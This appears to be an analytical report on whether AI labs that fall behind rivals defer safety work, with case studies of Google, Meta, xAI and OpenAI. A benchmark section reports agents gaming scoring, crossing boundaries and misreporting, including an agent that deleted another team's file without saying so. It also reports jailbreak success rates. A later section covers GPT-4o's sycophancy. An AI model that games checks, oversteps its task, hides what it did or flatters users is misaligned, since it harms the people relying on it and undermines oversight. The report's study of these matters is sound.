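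That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including some by outside testers. Before the model card came out, a Google manager had told TechCrunch that the company was treating the release as an experiment and had already tested the model for safety.

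If Google did finish its tests before the release, it postponed disclosure rather than testing. That is less serious, but outsiders couldn't check the tests while people were already using the model. Calling a publicly available model experimental also does little to limit the harm it can do.

Whether Google was behind depends on the measure. Evidence in an American antitrust case put Gemini at about 350 million monthly users that March, while Google estimated that ChatGPT had about 600 million. Google trailed in users but led on quality. Outsiders don't know which measure its managers were watching, so Google's example is weak evidence of how labs behave when they are behind.

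Google's position has since improved further. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own code red in December 2025 over Google's progress. If being behind had been the main cause of Google's deferrals, its safety practices should have improved noticeably as it caught up.

### Meta after Llama 4

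Meta is a better test of the prediction because it was clearly both behind and rich. It released two Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, and promoted the second-place LMArena ranking of one of them, Maverick. Meta had tuned the ranked version for conversation, and the version that developers could download came 32nd. Meta denied a separate rumor that it had trained the models on test questions. It then postponed a larger model, Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal attributed the delay to disappointing performance, so it was not a decision to put safety first.

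Meta responded by paying $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, in June 2025. It also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta doesn't seem to have started its search close to the problem. Shortening the safety tests would not have made Llama 4 a better model, so Meta had to look further away, like the drug company with too few new products.

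Meta changed its risk reviews around the same time. In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of the reviews in which staff had checked new features on apps such as Instagram and WhatsApp for harm to users. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and have people review new and complex issues. In October, it laid off some risk reviewers, saying technology could now do more of the work.

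A former executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would create more risk. If so, Meta's automation of its reviews was a deferral, but Llama 4's disappointing launch probably didn't cause it. The reviews mostly concerned Meta's apps, where the company wasn't similarly behind, and a company doesn't redesign such a large process in the few weeks between that launch and the first leaked plans.

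Meta's published safety work improved over the following year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, Meta's safety framework now describes in more detail how the company identifies risks and how a model might cause harm. The framework also covers loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a model. Meta also pays outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks.

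This runs against the prediction for a rich company that is behind. The first edition of the index, in 2024, gave Meta a failing grade, although Meta's models had a better reputation then than Llama 4 did later. New laws may explain the improvement better than Meta's position does. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta, xAI and the three leading developers all published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union.

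A fuller framework also doesn't show how much time testers get. The institute criticizes Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee and for suppressing dissent in other ways. People who might know about a shortened test there have good reason to keep quiet.

### xAI's missing documents

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after the leading labs started. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months, but missed the deadline. On July 8, its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the next day. The company apologized for the posts and blamed a faulty update to the instructions that shaped Grok's replies.

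xAI published no safety documentation with Grok 4. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Samuel Marks, one at Anthropic, publicly criticized the company. Both worked for competitors, but nobody disputed that the documents were missing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The model card came out on August 20, six weeks after the model, along with the overdue framework.

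Like Google in March, xAI skipped the documents when its model was ahead. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 first on its combined measure of model quality, above the best models from OpenAI and Google. However, xAI trailed badly in users and revenue and was less financially secure than Google or Meta. Bloomberg had reported in June that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month, which Musk dismissed as nonsense. At that rate, the $10 billion it raised around the time of the launch would have lasted ten months. xAI therefore doesn't fit the description of a lab with ample slack and may have been closer to the threatened firm that does whatever its leader thinks will save it.

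A much larger failure followed around the turn of 2026, when people used Grok to edit the clothes out of photographs of women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors. X restricted the feature in mid-January, after regulators in several countries opened investigations.

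CNN reported that month that several members of xAI's small safety team had recently left and that Musk had objected to restrictions on Grok. In February, a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI, and another said that Musk regarded safety as censorship. Half of xAI's 12 founders had left by then, though not necessarily over safety. Former employees may exaggerate, but the Future of Life Institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. It added that xAI's procedures did not tie dangerous test results to release decisions.

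xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026, which probably gave it more financial security. By the autumn it was behind on quality too. On November 10, according to International Business Times UK, Musk said that the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months.

xAI's safety record was therefore poor both when its model ranked first and when it didn't. A shortfall in quality can't explain a problem that was there without one. A shortfall in users could, but so could Musk's beliefs, and the former employees' accounts point to those.

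### How often their models cheat

Outside tests make it possible to compare developers without relying on what they publish. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps by themselves) cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach a goal. One agent, asked to free up shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

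These are some of the results, averaged over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

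These results partly support the idea that labs that are behind take less care. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and Grok 4.7 cheated about 12 times as often as the Claude model that Musk was hoping to overtake. But the cheating rates of Google's Flash model and Gemini 4 Neon are 55 percentage points apart, a wider gap than the one between Neon and Grok 4.7, even though both Google models were made under the same chief executive and safety framework. Differences in size or training could account for much of the gap between them, since Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models and this one belongs to an earlier generation than Neon.

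Between one model generation and the next, Google may also have learned to prevent cheating. Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14.1 percent for Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5. The uncertainty is considerable, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5 alone, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference between Neon and Flash.

The ranking also depends on which risk is tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest in a test of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. But GPT-6.2 Astra resisted requests for help with weapons better than Gemini 4 Neon. A single attempt to get around Astra's safeguards succeeded 1.4 percent of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological weapons, compared with 5.7 and 6.2 percent for Neon.

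Low cheating rates are weak evidence of a lab's priorities, because customers don't want an agent that fakes its work. Labs with the best researchers are probably also better at preventing cheating, so skill could explain why the leaders did well. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to developers.

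### Grades for the companies

The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring what companies decide. Seven experts graded nine developers using evidence up to June 3, 2026, and the institute averaged their grades. The last four columns show some of the areas the experts graded in July 2026.

| Developer | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Governance |
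|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | C | C− |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C− | D− | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | D− | D | F | F |

Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the ranking, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The letter grades exaggerate some of the changes. Meta's score of 1.32 was barely enough for a D+, which starts at 1.3, and xAI's 0.65 just missed the 0.7 needed for a D−. The institute had also added two measures of current harms, one covering major safety incidents, so part of xAI's fall may reflect a change in the grading. The institute also grades companies on whether they answer its survey, which Meta did and xAI did not.

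The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and companies can earn credit in its index for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. The index therefore partly measures agreement with the institute. Its criticisms of particular practices are more useful than its overall grades. For example, it was unclear who at Google could stop a release without the agreement of top executives. The Bard case had the same weakness, because reviewers could object but senior leaders decided.

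Google's overall grade rose from D+ or lower in 2024, when it was still catching up, to C by December 2025. This fits the idea that a stronger position leaves more room for safety, but the editions used different measures, and by 2026 Google had more experience and more laws to comply with. The grade was still C in July 2026, although OpenAI was by then worried about falling behind Google.

### Trailing, beliefs and culture

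Google's behavior in early 2023 is the best evidence that falling behind leads a lab to take more risk. Its leaders, profits and stated principles were much the same in January as in November, but a rival's success had put it behind, and within weeks it was planning to take more risk. Beliefs and culture usually change too slowly to explain such a quick shift. They may explain why the shift was so visible, because Google had many reviewers and a habit of caution that it could relax.

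xAI had much less to relax. Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years and signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but fear of a future catastrophe is compatible with impatience over tests and restrictions on a current product. Someone who sees such restrictions as censorship may not even regard removing them as a sacrifice of safety. The theory assumes that managers recognize two goals and put one off, which may be wrong for xAI.

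Evidence from these three companies alone can't show how much being behind matters, because the leaders might behave the same way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index reviewers found that Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. According to the Future of Life Institute, some of the companies made the commitment depend on what competitors do.

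Musk's prediction about Grok 5 allows a fairer test than most of these cases because the target was public before the release decision. He gave a range of two to three months from November 10, 2026, which is between January 10 and February 10, 2027. If xAI meets that target by releasing Grok 5 without a model card, being behind will be one plausible reason, though xAI's record with Grok 4 would have suggested the same outcome. It would be more surprising if xAI delayed the release to finish safety tests while Claude was still ahead, and that would count against both explanations.

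## OpenAI, 2023 to early 2025: promised computing power and shortened tests

OpenAI was ahead of Google, Meta and xAI for most of this period. ChatGPT had far more users than any rival chatbot, and other labs were trying to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Yet OpenAI's safety researchers said they were short of computing power and of time to test new models, which suggests that labs don't defer safety work only when they are behind.

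### A fifth of the chips

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, called 20 percent "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI's announcement also invited machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to apply. The pledge was a side payment that gave safety researchers a reason to join the company or stay.

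The team lasted less than a year. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that about six people familiar with the team's work all said it never received close to 20 percent. Its computing power came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

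OpenAI had promised a fifth of its chips to a team of about 25 people, but a member of the team said that managers often denied requests for a fraction of that amount, OODA Loop reports. Tech Brew, summarizing a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. A team that small might have struggled to use the full fifth, but this doesn't explain why managers denied the smaller requests.

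Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and may have exaggerated, but they also had strong reasons to keep quiet, since under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former employees could lose their shares if they criticized the company. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. The sources' accounts, given despite that threat, and Leike's public complaint are good evidence that the team got much less computing power than it expected, but the evidence about why is weaker.

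### Was the pledge broken?

OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources described three possible interpretations. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, they would give safety research roughly these amounts:

| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
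| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

A share of 1 to 2 percent is far too low for the first two interpretations but fits the third, which would give OpenAI until July 2027 to keep its promise. Waiting could also make the promise easier to keep. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, it would have 800 units in the fourth year, and the final 14 would be less than 2 percent of them.

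It was also unclear which work counted toward the promise. In 2023, OpenAI promised the computing power for "superintelligence alignment" and said this was in addition to its existing work on making products like ChatGPT safer. The next summer, five senators asked in *Letter to OpenAI* (Office of Senator Brian Schatz) what the company was doing to reach 20 percent, or what share it was actually using. According to NDTV, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon replied that OpenAI would uphold the promise, and Altman posted that the 20 percent was for "safety efforts across the entire company". Neither said how much OpenAI had used.

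OpenAI had a point, because its original announcement said it expected many teams to contribute. But Altman's version could also cover the work on current products that the announcement had treated as separate, and companies have business reasons to do much of that work anyway.

If a pledge of computing power has no schedule, other teams can easily end up using what was promised. Suppose the product team needs five units of computing power this month to keep ChatGPT running well, and the safety team wants the same five for an experiment. Customers will notice within days if managers refuse the product team, but managers can refuse the safety team without breaking the promise, because they can make up the difference later. They can reason the same way next quarter, and they may sincerely intend to catch up each time.

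The behavioral theory suggests why nobody corrects this. Managers look for a remedy when they miss a target, and OpenAI had set no yearly target. If it had promised five units a year and let an outside auditor check, the senators could have learned in 2024 whether it was behind. Instead, the shortage was visible mainly to the researchers whose requests managers had refused.

Those researchers also depended on Sutskever. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to get it more chips. This fits the idea that a policy commitment lasts only as long as the bargain that produced it. Another source disagreed and said the team had been short of computing power from the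 beginning. If so, the pledge was weak even while Sutskever was there to defend it, and internal politics explains less of the shortage.

OpenAI's leaders may have decided that other safety work was more useful. In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasized rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. If they sincerely changed their minds about how to prevent harm, they weren't deferring safety. But the Superalignment team also ran experiments that needed chips, such as using a weaker model to control a stronger one. And if OpenAI had shifted its efforts toward testing, its testers should have had more time, but they seem to have had less.

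### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024, a few days before Leike resigned. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. A Washington Post report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, found that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance and that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

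A representative of the testing team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "not the best way to do it". The representative said the team had held practice runs and arranged for human testers in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned OpenAI's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results.

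In April, the representative and company leaders had agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan is the best evidence that leaders took the tests seriously, because it let them keep their launch date without committing to the newest model. But it could help only if a week was long enough to find a problem.

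An OpenAI spokesperson denied cutting corners and pointed out that the company had initially held back some of the model's multimedia features for more safety work. The representative's admission deserves more weight than the denial. This was a deferral, though probably a mild one, since even the employees who complained expected the model to pass. It may also have been part of a pattern. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI that February, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates.

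The spokesperson said OpenAI would allow more time for testing in the future. The representative recalled that the team's reaction afterward was "Let's not do it again."

### From months to days

On April 11, 2025, less than a year after the GPT-4o launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Eight OpenAI staff members and outside testers said they had "just days" for evaluations that had once taken several months. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the hurry to competition, particularly from developers such as DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with.

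The Financial Times' sources also criticized how OpenAI tested its models. The company had committed to fine-tuning models (training them further on specialized data) to see whether someone could adapt them to help make biological weapons. It had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on a newer model, o3-mini, included a fine-tuning result only for GPT-4o. A former technical employee objected that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of models, called checkpoints, and then released different versions. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.

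GPT-4 is the usual standard of comparison. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022, and the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. It did so partly because it worried that a race between developers would lower safety standards. More than 50 outside experts helped look for dangers.

But comparing six months with a few days exaggerates the change. OpenAI spent part of the six months retraining GPT-4 and building safeguards. Its own staff attacked the launch version on March 10, 2023, four days before the release, although they had already tested similar versions. Testers were also already working with checkpoints, or earlier versions of the model. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, but never got the final version,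 which had some relevant improvements.

Forecasters hired by OpenAI predicted that delaying GPT-4 another six months would reduce the danger of a race, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*.

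Even so, GPT-4's testers had months to explore early versions and follow up strange results. Testers with only a few days have much less chance to find unexpected dangers or check whether an attempted fix worked.

OpenAI defended its shorter tests by saying that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation probably explains part of the change, because software can ask a model thousands of questions overnight, and that part wasn't a deferral of safety work. But automated tests mostly cover dangers that someone has already thought of, and automation doesn't explain why OpenAI fine-tuned only its older models. Outside testers, who may not have benefited much from OpenAI's automation, also complained about the lack of time.

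OpenAI had also lost many of the people who could have used the time well. Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI* a former researcher's estimate that nearly half the staff working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had left by August 2024. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* finds that OpenAI substantially cut its safety staff in the year before an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

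OpenAI later described giving outside testers early checkpoints, some without the usual safeguards, and letting several groups read a model's reasoning directly. This access can make each day of testing more useful, but it doesn't show how many days the testers got.

### Why would a leader hurry?

The theory predicts that rich but trailing labs will defer safety work, but OpenAI was not such a lab. Three other ideas from the theory might explain OpenAI's behavior: it was close to a target, success had raised its targets, or success had made its leaders overconfident.

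Being close to a target best explains the shortened tests, because OpenAI could meet a launch date by shortening them. Madsen found that airline accidents are most common when profits are just above or just below their target, which suggests that a leader with a shrinking lead could also cut tests short. By April 2025, OpenAI still had many more users than Google, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had just taken first place on LMArena. However, companies rarely rush a test unless a deadline is near, so almost any rushed test would seem to fit this explanation.

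Higher targets may better explain why OpenAI refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips. ChatGPT's success gave OpenAI millions of users to serve and a record to beat, so managers could feel that they were falling short even while they led. GPT-4 finished training three months before ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI began its six months of safety work before it had such a popular product to maintain. But ChatGPT was already very popular when OpenAI made the Superalignment pledge in July 2023, so this explanation holds only if the company's targets, or its need for chips, kept rising afterward.

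There is less evidence of overconfidence. Inviting people to a launch party before the tests suggests that leaders expected good results, but agreeing on a fallback plan suggests they knew the results might be bad. A company that felt it had plenty of chips to spare would also have had little reason to refuse small requests for them.

OpenAI's internal records could help distinguish these explanations. If managers shortened tests because they were close to a target, tests should have been shortest for models that were a few weeks behind schedule, and longer for those that were early or many months late. If they did so because their targets had risen, planning documents should show them raising their goals after each success, and tests should have become shorter even when no rival was close. If managers were overconfident, they would have shortened tests even for models with no launch date,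 and lowered their risk estimates without new evidence.

The most useful record on the computing power would show who got the chips that managers refused to give the Superalignment team. Rising targets would be a plausible cause of the refusals if the chips went to serving ChatGPT's users or training the next model. If some of the chips sat idle, the dispute over Altman's firing would explain the refusals better than any target.

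## OpenAI, April to December 2025: usage targets and a flattering model

Outsiders can usually only guess which targets a lab's managers were trying to meet when they deferred safety work, but reporters learned part of the answer for OpenAI in 2025. Its managers were watching how often people returned to ChatGPT, and by October they wanted 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI began tracking usage by the hour, day, week and month in early 2023. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told them that the tracking was controversial at first because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week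 had become an important measure of success.

### How the flattering update got through

That month, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers and OpenAI scores them on several "reward signals", such as whether they are correct and safe. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new signal in this update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

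These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also like to hear they are right. OpenAI initially assessed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in how reward signals are weighted can be enough to favor flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If ratings count for 30 percent of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.1 to 6.9. If they count for 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The numbers are invented, but they show how several changes that each looked beneficial, as OpenAI's did, could combine to produce a bad result.

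Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

This result was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then measured that approval again in the trial, so flattery would have improved both the training score and the trial result.

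The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before launch, although its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

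OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good metrics because of a few people's negative impressions. It launched the update, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI's managers changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours.

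The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the vibe check. OpenAI largely agreed, admitting in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### Was it a trade-off or a mistake?

The launch deferred safety work only if the vibe check counts as safety work, and OpenAI didn't treat it that way at the time. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Managers may have sincerely thought they were settling a question of taste. The company said only afterward that this kind of model could raise safety concerns by validating people's doubts, fueling their anger or urging them to act on impulse.

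OpenAI's choice of a replacement is better evidence of a trade-off. It went back to GG, a version from late March. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had posted made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in math, science and coding. This time, its leaders knew about the flattery and accepted some of it to keep those improvements.

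The Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized, and three died. The cases show that a chatbot's manner can matter a great deal, but they can't be used to measure the harm done by the April update, because it was available for only a few days and some of the people might have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation. The company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress or self-harm, so it couldn't tell how common the problem was.

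OpenAI also had reason to doubt that frequent use was a sign of success. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The chatbot may not have caused this, since lonely people may use it more. But a rising return rate could include both people who were getting worse and people who were getting useful help, and OpenAI couldn't distinguish them by the rate alone.

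### Six months of more caution

On May 2, OpenAI announced changes to its launch process. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

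OpenAI's promise to act on impressions addressed the bias toward goals that are easy to measure. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has kept that promise.

In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. A team of Stanford psychiatrists and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that it recognized mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and alerting parents if their children seemed to be planning to hurt themselves.

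OpenAI also began to measure a safety goal that it had previously judged by testers' impressions. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users and signs of a strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 percent. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

But some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model. In mid-October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some restrictions. Customers could choose a friendlier personality, and adults would later be able to have erotic conversations.

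### Code orange

The same month, Turley declared a "code orange". Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley had written of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and warned that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo listed goals, including the 5 percent increase in daily users.

This is unusually direct evidence of an aspiration level, because managers wrote down a numerical target and a deadline before anyone could know whether OpenAI would meet it. They also named a safer product as part of the problem.

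OpenAI was under pressure from Google, but it set its target relative to its own past usage. The newsletter Platformer reports that Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, a 44 percent increase, while ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer. OpenAI wanted only 5 percent growth over about the same length of time, and ChatGPT still had more weekly users than Gemini had monthly users.

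A year earlier, ChatGPT had been growing so fast that OpenAI complained of a shortage of computing power, according to Oreskovic and Clifford (2025). After that growth, flat usage would have looked like failure, even at a company with the most popular chatbot in the world. This supports the idea that success raised OpenAI's targets. That was harder to show for the period when OpenAI was refusing its safety researchers' requests for chips.

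A 5 percent shortfall is also small enough that giving the model a warmer personality might close it. If the theory is right, the temptation to weaken a safeguard should be strongest when the gap is this small. There is no public evidence that anyone weakened one because of the memo. Reporters have described only one of the memo's goals in detail, so it may also have included targets for users' well-being.

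The events from April to October fit the prediction that managers focus on safety after an incident and that this focus later fades. OpenAI worked on reducing its model's flattery after an embarrassing failure, then turned back to growth when it stalled. But the company didn't stop working on safety. Another October update helped the model recognize users in distress, and OpenAI planned to introduce age checks in December, with a more restrictive model for teenagers.

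### Code red

Google released Gemini 3 in November, and it outperformed OpenAI's best model on several measures. About two weeks later, on December 1, Altman raised the alert to "code red" in a memo. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote (SiliconANGLE, 2025). AP reports that he wanted a faster, more reliable chatbot with better personalization.

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, has since said the alert would help the company focus (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that OpenAI had issued such alerts before to make employees drop less important tasks for a single goal, which makes sequential attention a deliberate policy.

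The reported delays affected advertising, health and shopping agents, and Pulse, which prepares a daily digest for each user. Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025).

OpenAI postponed advertising to improve the chatbot, even though it needed the money. The Daily Upside reports that the company expected an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028, equal to three-quarters of its revenue. The delay suggests that its leaders were more worried about losing users than about short-term revenue.

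According to the memo, a new reasoning model due the following week would beat Gemini. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, ten days after the alert. Platformer reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a version of the model, matched or beat top professionals in 70.9 percent of comparisons on a test of office work across 44 occupations. Training a frontier model from scratch takes longer than ten days, so most of the work must have come before the memo. By then, managers could shorten only the final testing and preparation for launch.

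Whether they did so is unknown. The delayed projects that reporters list are all products, not safety tests or research, and pausing Sora could have freed chips and staff for testing. But reporters would be less likely to hear that testers had lost a few days than that the company had postponed its advertising. OpenAI had promised in April to keep publishing safety findings with every frontier model, but such findings don't necessarily show how long testers had or whether anyone objected to the launch.

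Altman's memo asked for "better use of user signals", which recalls the April failure. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which reports the request, interprets it as a decision to increase engagement even at the risk of more flattery. These signals include users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT asks for millions of times a day. A lab can use them to make a model more popular without making it much more capable. In a passage of the Wall Street Journal's report that the blogger ziyunli reproduces, people involved in training say that early versions of GPT-4o relied heavily on such signals but improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

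Futurism's reading is possible, but "better" use of the signals could also mean using them more carefully. By December, OpenAI had recently had a problem with flattery and had promised to test for it. Comparing whether later versions of ChatGPT flattered users more than GPT-5 did would be a useful check.

ChatGPT's growth seems to have recovered around the time of the alert or afterward. The Decoder later reported that OpenAI said ChatGPT was growing again. It is unclear whether the company reached its 5 percent target by the end of the year.

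### A safety standard that depends on rivals

OpenAI wrote part of its response to competition into its safety policy. On April 15, 2025, nine days before the flattering update began to reach users, it published a new version of that policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers three kinds of dangerous capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

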